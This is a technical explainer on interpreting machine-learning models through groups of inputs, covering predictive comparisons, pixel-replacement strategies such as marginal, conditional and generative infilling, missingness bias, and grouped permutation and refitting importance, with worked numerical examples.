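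A conviction for murder, rape or robbery raises the predicted probability of prison by 0.36 on average, compared with offences such as weapons or driving charges. An earlier stay in state prison raises it by 0.29. Switching a person to another county changes it by a root mean square of 0.32. These figures don't show that the county matters nearly as much as a murder charge, because positive and negative differences can cancel in an average but not in a root mean square. Uncertainty about the model also inflates the county figure, because the estimator squares the difference for each simulated draw of the parameters. Even a county effect centred on zero would therefore produce a positive number.

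Gelman and Pardoe describe the switch inconsistently. In the text, the two people compared share all individual characteristics but differ in the county-level inputs and the county's own effect. In the graph's caption, only the county's own effect changes.

If the text is right, 0.32 is the value for a group of seven inputs: the label and six characteristics, such as the crime rate and the unemployment rate. If the caption is right, it is the value for the label alone and measures differences between counties that the six characteristics don't explain. The comparison for the whole group shows how much it matters where a person is sentenced, while the comparison for the label shows whether the six characteristics miss anything important.

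The two figures could differ in either direction, since the characteristics might widen the gap between two counties or partly close it. None of the six has an average comparison above 0.12 in absolute value, but the table above shows that a joint comparison can be large even when the separate ones are small. Changing only the label also produces cases that can't occur, such as one county's label with another county's unemployment rate.

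Kümpel and Hoffmann (2022), in *A Formal Framework for Generalized Reporting Methods in Parametric Settings*, require the analyst to state an assumption about how the other inputs vary when the input of interest changes. Their framework covers regressions with a fixed set of unknown coefficients and one input of interest at a time. The analyst can treat all inputs as independent, let only the input of interest vary independently of the rest, or give the rest the distribution they have at each value of the input of interest. For categorical inputs, this choice can determine how many inputs change. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and are always equal in the data. If x₁ varies independently, switching it from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. If x₂ follows its distribution given x₁, it switches too, and the output rises by 2.

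The sentencing graph's caption corresponds to a label that varies independently. The description in the text falls between the options, because the county's characteristics follow the label while the person's characteristics stay fixed. Kümpel and Hoffmann show that a simpler version of the average predictive comparison, from a textbook by Gelman and Hill, is a special case of their framework. This version lets the input of interest vary independently and averages the slope evenly between a low and a high value.

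### Estimating a comparison from pairs of cases

To estimate the averages, one needs values of u that are realistic for a given v. Data rarely contain two cases that match exactly on every other input, so Gelman and Pardoe use all pairs and give more weight to closer matches. For cases i and j, their estimator keeps vᵢ and replaces uᵢ with uⱼ. The weight of the pair is

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + D²)

where D is the Mahalanobis distance between vᵢ and vⱼ, which measures how far apart they are in standard deviations and adjusts for correlations. A perfect match gets a weight of 1, and a pair two standard deviations apart gets 0.2. Applying their estimator for categorical inputs to a vector u gives

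Δ̂ = √( Σ wᵢⱼ ( f(uⱼ, vᵢ) − f(uᵢ, vᵢ) )² / Σ wᵢⱼ )

The whole vector uⱼ comes from one real case, so its values always occur together in the data. Whether they fit with vᵢ depends on how good the match is.

The match gets worse quickly as the number of other inputs grows. If cases are spread evenly over p dimensions, the number of cases at distance D grows in proportion to D^(p−1). At large distances each case's weight shrinks roughly as 1/D², so their total weight is roughly proportional to D^(p−3). With more than three other inputs, distant cases therefore outweigh close ones. Keeping only the nearest few matches for each case reduces the problem, unless even those are far away.

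With images, there are no close matches. If the dog photograph from the first section is 100 by 100 pixels and the group is one cell of the three-by-three grid, about 8,900 other pixels have to match. For normally distributed pixels, D² between two random images averages 17,800, with a standard deviation of only about 267. Even the best match among a million images would have a D² of about 16,500, which gives it about 8% more weight than a typical image. Because the weights are nearly equal, the estimator effectively replaces the cell with the same cell from a random photograph, regardless of the surrounding pixels. This is marginal replacement, although the weights were meant to approximate conditional replacement.

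Real pixels are not normally distributed, so their distances would vary more. However, the Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix of the other inputs, and with 8,900 images or fewer, the estimated matrix for 8,900 pixels has no inverse. A common substitute, the pseudo-inverse, generally puts every pair of images at exactly the same distance, which makes all the weights equal. Methods for images therefore have to choose or generate replacement pixels in some other way.

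### Finite steps and derivatives

Calculus has its own way of handling a change in several inputs. The directional derivative is the rate at which f changes as the inputs start to move along a vector h = (h₁, …, hₙ):

h₁ · ∂f/∂x₁ + … + hₙ · ∂f/∂xₙ

The directional derivative needs a direction but no step size. For a smooth model, it is a weighted sum of the single-input derivatives, so it adds no information about a group beyond those derivatives. It can also miss the effect of a finite change. For the function x₁x₂, both derivatives are zero at (0, 0), so the directional derivative is zero in every direction, yet moving both inputs to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. Along the straight path between these points, the output is t² after a fraction t of the step, so its slope rises from 0 to 2. The finite change equals the average slope, which is 1.

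Derivatives are even less useful for models built from decision trees. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) fit a tree to data that follow a quadratic curve. The tree's predictions form a staircase, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. At x = −2.5, for example, the derivative is zero, but a step of 1 crosses a jump and changes the prediction. A step is more likely to cross a jump when several inputs move together. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend using finite differences instead of derivatives for this kind of interpretation.

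### Forward marginal effects

Scholbeck and colleagues define the forward marginal effect of a step h as f(x + h) − f(x), where x holds the actual values of a case and h is zero for all inputs outside the group. Unlike Gelman and Pardoe, they don't divide by the step size, so the same definition works for any number of inputs. Averaging over all cases gives the average effect of that step. The analyst has to choose h, which sets both the direction and the length of the step.

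A joint effect generally combines the separate effects of the inputs with their interaction, and separating these takes some care. *Counterfactual comparisons* gives an example from the HIV experiment for a participant aged 18 to 35 who lives at a distance of 2 from the test centre. Adding the incentive raises the predicted probability by 0.465, adding one unit of distance lowers it by 0.029, and making both changes raises it by 0.437. The separate effects seem to add up to the joint effect, which would mean no interaction.

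However, the two effects add up only because the chapter computes the effect of distance for someone who already has the incentive. The effects of successive changes always sum to their joint effect. The model's published coefficients imply that the extra distance lowers the probability by 0.038 for the same person without the incentive. Computed from this common starting point, the separate effects sum to 0.427, which is about 0.01 less than the joint effect, and this difference is the interaction on the probability scale.

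The same issue arises in Scholbeck and colleagues' main example, a model of house prices in Boston's census tracts. They first lower the crime rate by 5 on the dataset's scale, and then lower it together with the concentration of nitrogen oxides. For most tracts, the joint change raises the predicted price more than the change in crime alone. This pattern doesn't require an interaction, although they present the comparison as a way to evaluate interactions. In a purely additive model, cleaner air would raise the price by the same amount whatever happened to crime, and the joint effect would still be larger. Their own theorem shows that the joint effect includes every term of the model that involves a changed input, even the terms that involve only one.

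The effect of a whole step may not apply to part of it, so Scholbeck and colleagues report a non-linearity measure with each effect. They draw a straight line from the prediction at the start of the step to the prediction at the end and calculate 1 − A/B, where A is the average squared gap between the model's predictions and this line, and B is the average squared gap between the predictions and their mean along the path. A value of 1 means that half the step has half the effect. For the model x₁x₂ and a step from (0, 0) to (1, 1), A is 1/30 and B is 4/45, so the measure is 0.625. The measure is negative if the mean fits the predictions along the path better than the line does.

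The measure assumes that all inputs move in proportion, which the paper acknowledges is somewhat restrictive. A value of 1 doesn't show what would happen if one input completed its step and another went only halfway. The measure is also undefined if the prediction stays constant along the path, because A and B are then both zero. This happens for 2x₁ − 2x₂ when both inputs rise by the same amount.

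A large step can move a case outside the range of the training data, where predictions are unreliable. In one simulation, Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on values between −5 and 5. The effects of a step of 1 became irregular for starting values above 4, because the step then ended outside that range. Changing several inputs at once can also produce a combination that never occurs, even if each input stays within its usual range. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest shrinking the steps for individual inputs until the end point is plausible, or dropping the case. Either remedy changes what the average measures, because it then covers smaller changes or fewer cases.

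Effects of opposite sign can also cancel in an average. Scholbeck and colleagues address this with a regression tree rather than a root mean square. The tree divides the cases into subgroups with similar effects, and they report an average for each subgroup. For example, adding one room per dwelling raises the predicted price by $5,430 on average, but the standard deviation of the effect is 68% of that average. In one subgroup of 113 tracts, the average is $6,790 and the standard deviation is 31% of it. Lowering the crime rate by 5 raises the predicted price by about $860 in the tracts with the most crime and by $1,370 to $1,490 in two other subgroups. Changing several inputs at once still produces one number per case, so the same procedure works for groups of inputs.

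## What should stand in for a group of pixels that is removed?

A method that removes a dog's ear from a photograph has to put other pixels in its place. These can be a fixed colour, a blurred copy of the ear, a piece of another photograph or a plausible reconstruction, and the method measures something different with each replacement.

### Constant colours and blur

Painting a region black shows how the output would change if that region were black. This takes only one run of the model per region and is easy to reproduce. But a black region has edges and a shape of its own, so blacking out exactly the pixels of a dog leaves a dog-shaped hole. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that replacing pixels with a fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information, and that masking at random can add some. In an example from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman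 and colleagues, 2022), the convolutional network ResNet-50 correctly classifies a photograph of a flatworm, but classifies it as a crossword puzzle once random squares are black. Using the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel distorted the predictions about as much as black did.

Blurring a region tests whether its fine detail matters, since coarse shapes and colours survive. Jain and colleagues found that blur distorted the network's predictions less than a constant colour did, but they could still roughly recognise the objects in completely blurred images. If blurring a region barely changes the output, the region may be unimportant, or the blurred copy may still show enough of it to keep the output nearly the same.

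### Marginal and conditional replacement

Marginal replacement fills the removed region without regard to the remaining pixels, for example with the same region of random photographs, and averages the model's output over many such draws. This measures how the output depends on the region when the region varies independently of the rest of the image. It also produces combinations that never occur, such as a dog with part of a car wheel where its ear should be.

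Conditional replacement fills the removed region with samples that fit the remaining pixels and averages the resulting predictions, to measure how much the prediction depends on information that only this region provides. This requires a model of the data in addition to the classifier, and errors in that model affect the scores. The method can also assign a score of zero to a region that the classifier uses.

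For example, suppose an image consists of two patches, A and B, which are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model returns A and ignores B. In the image to explain, both patches are 1, so the model outputs 1.

We code black as 0 and white as 1. Marginal removal replaces A with 0 or 1 with equal probability, which lowers the expected output to 0.5. Half of these draws combine A = 0 with B = 1, an image that never occurs. Conditional removal has no effect because B = 1 implies A = 1, so every draw restores the original value. If we remove both patches together, both rules draw (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and the expected output falls to 0.5. The table shows the drop in output under each rule.

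| Replacement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The conditional scores correctly show that the two patches contain the same information, but they don't show which patch the model uses. A model that returned B instead of A would get the same conditional scores. More generally, Lin and colleagues prove that any two models that agree on all realistic inputs get the same conditional scores. Marginal and baseline scores can distinguish such models because they also depend on what the models do with unrealistic inputs.

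Conditional Shapley values also don't show which patch the model uses, because they split the credit equally between A and B, as in the earlier example of two equal inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) analyses a version in which B matches A only with some probability p, and describes the conditional credit for B as misleading. When both patches are 1, that credit is p/2 − 1/4, or 0.2 for p = 0.9.

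### When grouping removes the disagreement

The two rules agree about the pair because the inputs outside it carry no information about A or B. More generally, if a group is independent of all the remaining inputs, knowing those inputs doesn't change the group's distribution. Both rules then draw from the same distribution and give the same score for any model.

This requires drawing the whole group from one case, because drawing its members separately would bring back the impossible combinations. For example, a model that returns 1 if A and B differ and 0 otherwise always returns 0 on real images. It still returns 0 if we draw A and B together, but its expected output is 0.5 if we draw them separately.

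Grouping doesn't help if inputs outside the group still reveal what was removed. Suppose a third patch, C, also always matches A and B. Conditional removal of A and B then has no effect, because C determines both, while marginal removal still lowers the output by 0.5. Adding C to the group makes the two methods agree again. In a photograph, however, we might have to add the whole image before the group is fully independent of the rest, because pixels at the edge of a region resemble their neighbours outside it, and lighting and background connect distant parts of the scene. Large regions can still reduce the disagreement, since their interiors are harder to predict from outside.

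### Prediction difference analysis

Prediction difference analysis measures how a classifier's output changes when part of the input is unknown. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced it in 2008 for one input at a time, with marginal replacement. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues extended it to image patches and conditional replacement.

Their method slides a square window across the image. At each position, it draws new pixels for the window from a multivariate normal distribution, given the pixels in a slightly larger square around it. It runs the classifier on each of ten such images and averages the ten probabilities. If p is the original probability of the class and q is this average, the window's score is the weight of evidence:

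log₂( p / (1 − p) ) − log₂( q / (1 − q) )

A positive score means that the window supports the class. The windows overlap, so each pixel gets the average score of all the windows that contain it. The resulting map has a value for every pixel, but these values come from removing whole windows.

The logarithm gives more weight to changes near certainty. When masking part of the dog photograph lowered the classifier's confidence by 28 points, from 95% to 67%, the weight of evidence was 3.2. For a drop of the same size from 50% to 22%, it is only 1.8.

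Zintgraf and colleagues mostly used windows of 10 by 10 pixels inside squares of 14 by 14, so the replacement depended only on a border two pixels wide. High scores were more concentrated around the object with conditional replacement than with marginal replacement, which gave high scores to parts of a saxophone even though they were easy to predict from their neighbours. In a picture of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the classification but parts of its body counted against it, probably because they supported the network's second choice, a white wolf.

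The size of the window also matters. Removing single pixels had a measurable effect, which surprised the researchers, but the pattern of pixels for and against the class was hard to interpret. Very large windows produced blurry maps. The analysis took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

This visual evidence doesn't establish which map describes the network better. If a network recognises balloons by the sky behind them, a map concentrated on the balloon would be wrong, even though it looks more sensible. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that AlexNet, one of the networks they tested, may rely on such context.

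They also expected better generative models to improve the results by giving even less weight to predictable pixels. The matching patches show the risk. With a model good enough to reconstruct a dog's ear from the rest of the dog, the ear would score near zero even if the classifier relied on it. The score therefore depends on both the classifier and how well the replacement model predicts the missing pixels.

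### Infilling by a generative model

A generative model can fill the hole with realistic content. Averaging the classifier's outputs over many generated versions is a form of conditional replacement, while using only one version describes a single alternative image. Suppose a patch is 1, the remaining pixels leave a 70% chance that it is 1 and a 30% chance that it is 0, and the classifier returns the patch's value. Filling in the most likely value leaves the output at 1, but averaging over both possibilities lowers it to 0.7.

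Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, call methods that use a single reconstruction "potentially unreliable" for this kind of analysis. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, add that such replacement methods are often complex and can introduce their own artefacts. For instance, a generator trained mostly on dogs with pointed ears might draw a pointed ear on a spaniel. The change in the explained model's output would then partly reflect the generator's training data.

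### PredDiff and its interaction measure

PredDiff, a later version of prediction difference analysis with a fuller theory, starts from an identity in probability. If the classifier returns true probabilities and the replacements follow the true conditional distribution, the classifier's average output over the replacements is exactly the probability of the class given the remaining pixels. This is a strong argument for conditional replacement, because the result has a meaning outside the explanation method. Neither condition holds exactly in practice. Blücher and colleagues adjust the classifier's confidence to bring its outputs closer to true probabilities, but the replacement model remains an approximation.

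For classifiers, PredDiff scores a removal by log₂ p − log₂ q instead of the weight of evidence, which can change which region ranks higher. The drop from 95% to 67% scores 0.5 and the drop from 50% to 22% scores 1.2, whereas the weight of evidence ranks the first drop higher.

PredDiff also measures the interaction between two groups as a joint effect, which is the effect of removing both groups minus the effects of removing each one alone. For the matching patches, subtracting the conditional effects would give 0.5 − 0 − 0 = 0.5, which would wrongly suggest an interaction in a model that uses only A. PredDiff avoids this by drawing each group's replacement without regard to the other group. The separate effects are then 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so the joint effect is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.

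To get this right, PredDiff has to evaluate the model at A = 0 and B = 1, a combination that never occurs. It therefore uses marginal replacement between the two groups, even though it conditions on all other inputs. Blücher and colleagues similarly conclude that, for interaction measures based on Shapley values, only marginal replacement guarantees a result of zero for a model without interactions.

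The measure detects redundancy. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), if the inputs are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, removing either one alone leaves the expected output at 1. Removing both lowers it to 0.75, so their joint effect is 0.25.

Blücher and colleagues applied PredDiff to handwritten digits, divided into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. For a five, they found a strong joint effect between the upper-left corner of the digit and the white space at the lower right. They also analysed five photographs of birds, divided into superpixels. The largest joint effects were between the superpixels with the highest individual scores, while those between randomly chosen superpixels were usually small. PredDiff can test a few chosen pairs without computing all the others.

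These experiments demonstrate the interaction measure but don't test the conditional theory very well. Blücher and colleagues filled the digits with a "train-set imputer" and the birds with a "histogram imputer". The names suggest that these reuse training values and colour frequencies and don't reconstruct the missing region from its surroundings. They leave the effect of this choice to future work.

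### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers disagree about whether marginal or conditional replacement should be the default. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal replacement for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement for risk management. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice depends on the purpose. They call marginal replacement "interventional" and conditional replacement "observational".

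The case for marginal replacement is clearest for a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know what would change the bank's decision. Changing an input that the model doesn't use can't help her, but conditional replacement can still give that input credit. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit because it is correlated with the other inputs, although the model never used it.

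They also tested both rules on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they set up to ten inputs to their average values, in order from the highest Shapley value down, and measured the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, so the test illustrates the argument but adds no independent evidence for it. The model was linear on the scale they measured, and in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of an input is exactly the change from setting it to its average.

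Conditional replacement can be better when the aim is to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues used the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal Shapley values, because genes the lasso had dropped could still get credit. However, marginal Shapley values did about as well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

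A more general argument against marginal replacement is that it forces models to extrapolate. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) makes this argument about shuffling a column of a table, which is marginal replacement applied to a whole dataset. If the data include both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column to measure its importance would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

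In one simulation, the outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with it, so the data include almost no cases where x₁ is high and x₂ is low. A random forest still makes predictions for such cases, but some of its trees rely on training cases where both inputs are high, and others on cases where both are low. Lowering x₂ while x₁ stays high can therefore change the prediction a lot, which makes x₂ look important.

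In a larger simulation with ten inputs, random forests and neural networks ranked two correlated inputs above three others with the same true effect. Linear models didn't, because they extrapolate along a straight line. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, again criticize unrestricted shuffling and propose restricted alternatives. One method converts each input to a normal scale, predicts it from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the result back. The new points follow the distribution of the data if the rescaled inputs are jointly normal, which is unlikely for the pixels of photographs.

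A defender of marginal replacement could reply that the forest does use x₂, since its output changes when x₂ changes. Both sides are right about the forest, but they disagree about whether its behaviour on inputs that never occur should count. It should count for the loan applicant if she can change one input without changing the others, because her next application may be such an unusual case. That behaviour matters less to a scientist studying the data.

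The choice is harder for an auditor, because a dishonest lender could exploit either rule. Lin and colleagues note earlier work showing that a model can be modified to hide its use of a sensitive input from methods such as SHAP. Such a model could discriminate against realistic applicants but behave harmlessly on the unrealistic combinations of inputs that marginal replacement produces. Conditional replacement avoids these combinations, but if an applicant's postcode and name reveal their ethnicity, removing ethnicity alone would have little effect, even if the model used it directly.

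### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for errors that come from the replacement pixels. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer on 10,000 photographs, removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels. When they blacked out half the patches at random, ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated classes far too often, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once they had masked a quarter of the image, most of ResNet-50's new predictions were only weakly related to the original class.

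The bias also affects explanations. LIME, a widely used method, scores regions by removing random sets of them and fitting a linear model to the network's outputs. Each region's score is its weight in that model. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50, filling removed regions with each of eight colours. The top-scoring regions for different colours overlapped barely more than random selections would. In a deletion test, removing the regions LIME ranked highest changed the network's predictions about as quickly as removing random ones.

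With a vision transformer, one can also remove patches of an image without replacing them. The model divides the image into patches and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. It processes the tokens as a set of any size, so the tokens of a region can be left out. When tokens were removed this way, the transformer kept most of its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing, and removing the regions that LIME ranked highest had a clearly larger effect than removing random ones.

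Part of this advantage comes from the transformer itself, since it was also less biased than ResNet-50 when both received black patches. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Dropping tokens is less precise for superpixels, because Jain and colleagues had to drop every token that contained any removed pixel. The positions of the remaining tokens also reveal the outline of the removed region.

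Training convolutional networks on images with half the patches blacked out largely solved the problem and made LIME's explanations distinguishable from random ones. But the retrained network is a different model, so explanations of it may not apply to the original.

More recent work on medical images suggests that transformers don't fully escape the bias. Sridhar and colleagues describe a vision transformer that correctly detects a brain tumour but changes its prediction to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, even though the tumour remains visible. Their method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear transformation to its class scores, trained so that the prediction for a masked image matches the prediction for the complete one. MCal often reduced the bias more than masking the transformer's attention to the missing patches, a technique they adapted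 from Jain and colleagues. On the brain scans, however, retraining the network worked better than MCal.

Their measure of bias is imperfect because it compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and complete images, and treats any difference as bias. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour and we mask every pixel. The best guess for each scan is then "tumour", so an ideal model would predict it every time and get a poor score of 0.51, where 0 means no bias. But a model that guessed "tumour" at random 60% of the time would score 0.

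MCal is trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the masked region contains the tumour, so training favours corrections that hide the effect of removing the tumour. With MCal, LIME would explain the network and its correction together, and its scores could differ from those for the network alone, which is what doctors use.

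## How is a group's importance estimated across a dataset?

The importance of a group over a dataset is usually the increase in the model's error when the information in the group is removed. Methods differ in how they remove it and in whether they retrain the model afterwards.

### Permuting and refitting

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) defines four such differences. Let L be a loss such as the squared error, X_G the inputs in group G, X_−G the other inputs, and X̃ the inputs of another case drawn at random.

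- Permuting the group: E L(f(X̃_G, X_−G), Y) − E L(f(X), Y)
- Permuting everything except the group: E L(f(X̃), Y) − E L(f(X_G, X̃_−G), Y)
- Refitting without the group: E L(f_−G(X_−G), Y) − E L(f(X), Y)
- Refitting with only the group: E L(c, Y) − E L(f_G(X_G), Y)

Here f_−G and f_G are models retrained on the reduced data, and c is a constant prediction such as the mean of Y. The first difference measures how much worse this model does without the group when it still has all the other inputs. The second measures how much the group helps the same model when the other inputs are scrambled. The third and fourth use the retrained models, so they describe what a training algorithm can achieve without the group and with only the group, respectively. A hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a scan needs the third measure, and one that can afford only one kind of test needs the fourth.

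To permute a group, one shuffles its columns together, so that the values in it still come from one case.

To compare the measures, suppose that y = f = x₁ + x₂, that each input has a variance of 1, and that the loss is the squared error. The model starts with no error. Permuting x₁ creates an error of x̃₁ − x₁, the difference between two independent draws, so the mean loss is twice the variance of x₁, or 2. Permuting both inputs together gives a mean loss of twice the variance of their sum. If the inputs are independent, the sum has a variance of 2 and the mean loss is 4, which equals the total from permuting each input alone. If the inputs are identical, the sum is 2x₁, its variance is 4, and the mean loss is 8. The table gives all four measures, assuming that retraining finds the best possible model.

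| Measure | One input, independent | Both, independent | One input, identical | Both, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permute the group | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Permute all but the group | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Refit without the group | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Refit with only the group | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Permuting both inputs raises the error twice as much as refitting without them, because the permuted model uses wrong values, whereas the retrained model predicts the mean. The model contains no interaction, so the difference between 8 and 2 + 2 comes entirely from the correlation. For a correlation of ρ, permuting both raises the error by 4(1 + ρ). The second measure for one input is 2 + 4ρ, which is negative below ρ = −0.5. Permuting x₂ alone then raises the error more than replacing both values with a pair from another case, because the two values in a real pair largely cancel.

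The same arithmetic explains a simulation by Au and colleagues. They generated 1,000 cases with three groups of ten inputs. Groups 1 and 2 were near copies of each other and both carried a signal U, group 3 carried an independent signal V, and the outcome was 2U + V plus a little noise. They trained a support vector machine, a flexible nonlinear model. The "expected" columns below show the values for a model that takes half of 2U from each copy.

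| Measure | Group 1 | Expected | Group 3 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permute the group | 2.64 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Permute all but the group | 6.04 | 6 | 1.76 | 2 |
| Refit without the group | −0.01 | 0 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Refit with only the group | 3.93 | 4 | 0.58 | 1 |

Group 2 scored almost the same as group 1 throughout. The permutation scores depend on how much this particular model relied on each copy. If it had used only group 1, the permutation scores would have been 8 for group 1 and 0 for group 2, while the refitting scores would not have changed.

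Au and colleagues prefer refitting when groups are correlated because they consider it not misleading in that case. It can still mislead someone who discards every group with a score near zero, since they would discard both groups 1 and 2 and lose four fifths of the variance. Their remedy is a sequential search that starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the group that reduces the error most. Over 100 random splits of the data, the search chose group 1 first 46 times and group 2 first 54 times. It always added group 3 second, which cut the mean squared error from 1.2 to 0.2. Adding the remaining copy reduced the error by more than a very low threshold in only 15 splits.

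### Correlation within groups and group size

Even when groups are independent of each other, correlation inside them can change their importance scores. Au and colleagues simulated data in which three groups of ten inputs affect the outcome through the same formula and a fourth group has no effect. With correlations of about 0.9 inside every group, the first three groups got equal scores. When the correlation in groups 2 and 3 was lowered, their scores fell. Group 3, the least correlated, scored less than half as much as group 1 under the permutation methods, and the distortion was worse for a random forest than for a support vector machine. The forest tended to make its first splits on inputs from group 1, including those with no influence on the outcome.

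Part of the drop is genuine, although Au and colleagues treat all of it as an artefact. Groups with the same formula can differ in importance because the variance of a group's contribution depends on how much its inputs vary and how they are correlated. The inputs in group 3 varied less and were less correlated. A rough calculation from the simulation's design gives group 3's contribution about a quarter less variance than group 1's. The rest of the drop would then come from what the models failed to learn.

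Larger groups also tend to score higher because they contain more inputs. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data analysis*, divide the permutation score by the number of inputs because they prefer the smaller of two equally important groups. Au and colleagues give a counterexample with the outcome 2x₁ + 2x₃ + 2x₇ plus noise, where one group contains x₁ to x₆ and the other contains x₇ and x₈. The first group is twice as important because it has two useful inputs and the second has one. Dividing by group size changes their relative scores from 2 and 1 to 2/6 and 1/2, so the second group ranks higher. The normalised score may suit someone who pays for each input, but it doesn't measure how much the group as a whole contributes.

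Gregorutti and colleagues developed their measure for functional data, in which each case includes whole curves, such as a sensor's readings over time. They describe a curve by its wavelet coefficients, each measuring its fluctuation at one time scale and around one moment. Putting all of a curve's coefficients into one group gives a score for the curve. A full set of coefficients determines the curve exactly, so permuting them together is the same as swapping whole curves between cases. Because the normalised score is divided by group size, recording the same curve twice as often doubles the number of coefficients and halves the score, even if the extra readings add no information.

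### Confidence intervals for a group

Au and colleagues report how much their scores vary between repetitions, but this variation is not a margin of error for the importance in the population. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) makes such a margin possible by defining importance without reference to a particular model. Let V measure how well a function predicts, for example by R² or negative mean squared error. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) restates the definition of a group's importance as V for the best function in a rich class minus V for the best function in that class whose output never depends on the group. This difference is a property of the population, like a country's average height, so we can estimate it from a sample and give a confidence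 interval.

For the squared error, the calculation is short. One trains a model with the group and another without it, and then computes for each test case i the difference dᵢ between their squared errors. If d̄ is the average difference, s its standard deviation and n the number of test cases, an approximate 95% interval is

d̄ ± 1.96 · s/√n

For example, if dropping a group raises the mean squared error by 0.30 on 1,000 cases and s is 1.5, the interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.39.

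This works even with machine learning models, which approach the best function slowly, because the best function minimizes the loss. The loss is flat at its minimum, so an error of size e in the fitted function raises the loss by only about e². The theorem requires e to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 cases, that threshold is 0.1, and its square is 0.01, the same order as ordinary sampling error. A model whose error shrinks more slowly could bias the interval. Training on one part of the data and testing on another removes the need for a further condition that limits how complex the models may be.

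The simple interval is unreliable when the true importance is zero. The two models then approach the same function, so the differences dᵢ and their average both approach zero, and the formula no longer describes the remaining error. Scoring the two models on separate halves of the test data avoids this problem but widens the interval. Intervals of this kind also don't measure a group's importance to a model already in use, which may rely on a group that the best possible model doesn't need.

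### Permuting a block conditionally

Refitting a large network once for every group can take too long, and ordinary permutation evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (Chamma, Thirion and Engemann, 2023) therefore applies conditional replacement to blocks of inputs instead of single inputs.

When many inputs are correlated, each one loses almost all of its conditional importance. If 100 normally distributed inputs have pairwise correlations of 0.8, the other 99 leave only about 20% of any one input's variance unexplained. At a correlation of 0.99, they leave about 1%. Conditional permutation can change only this unexplained part, so every input looks unimportant, even if the model relies strongly on the group.

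The method of Chamma and colleagues, block-based conditional permutation importance, handles a group in four steps:

1. Train a random forest to predict the group's inputs from all the other inputs.
2. Subtract the predictions from the actual values to get residuals, the part of the group that the other inputs don't reveal.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the test cases, keeping each case's residuals together, and add them back to the predictions.
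4. Run the unchanged model on the rebuilt inputs and record how much the squared error rises, averaged over several shuffles.

Shuffling residuals produces plausible values only if their distribution doesn't depend on the other inputs. *Measuring Variable Importance in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Confidence* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under this assumption, half the conditional score approaches the total Sobol index, E[Var(f(X) | X_−G)], which is the average variance left in the output once the other inputs are known. The score from refitting without the group approaches the same index. In the sum x₁ + x₂ with normal inputs and a correlation of 0.9, conditional permutation of x₁ raises the error by 0.38, and refitting without x₁ raises it by 0.19. Paillard and colleagues found that, for models that predict how much a patient benefits from a treatment,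 conditional permutation gave less variable estimates than refitting, especially in small samples or with complex models.

Chamma and colleagues test the null hypothesis that a group adds no information about the outcome once the other inputs are known. They divide the group's average score by a standard deviation and compare the ratio with a normal distribution. They claim that, in large samples and with a model that learns fast enough, the test controls the type-I error, the share of irrelevant groups that it declares relevant. A non-significant group may still predict the outcome well by itself. For example, both copies in the simulation by Au and colleagues would satisfy the null hypothesis almost exactly.

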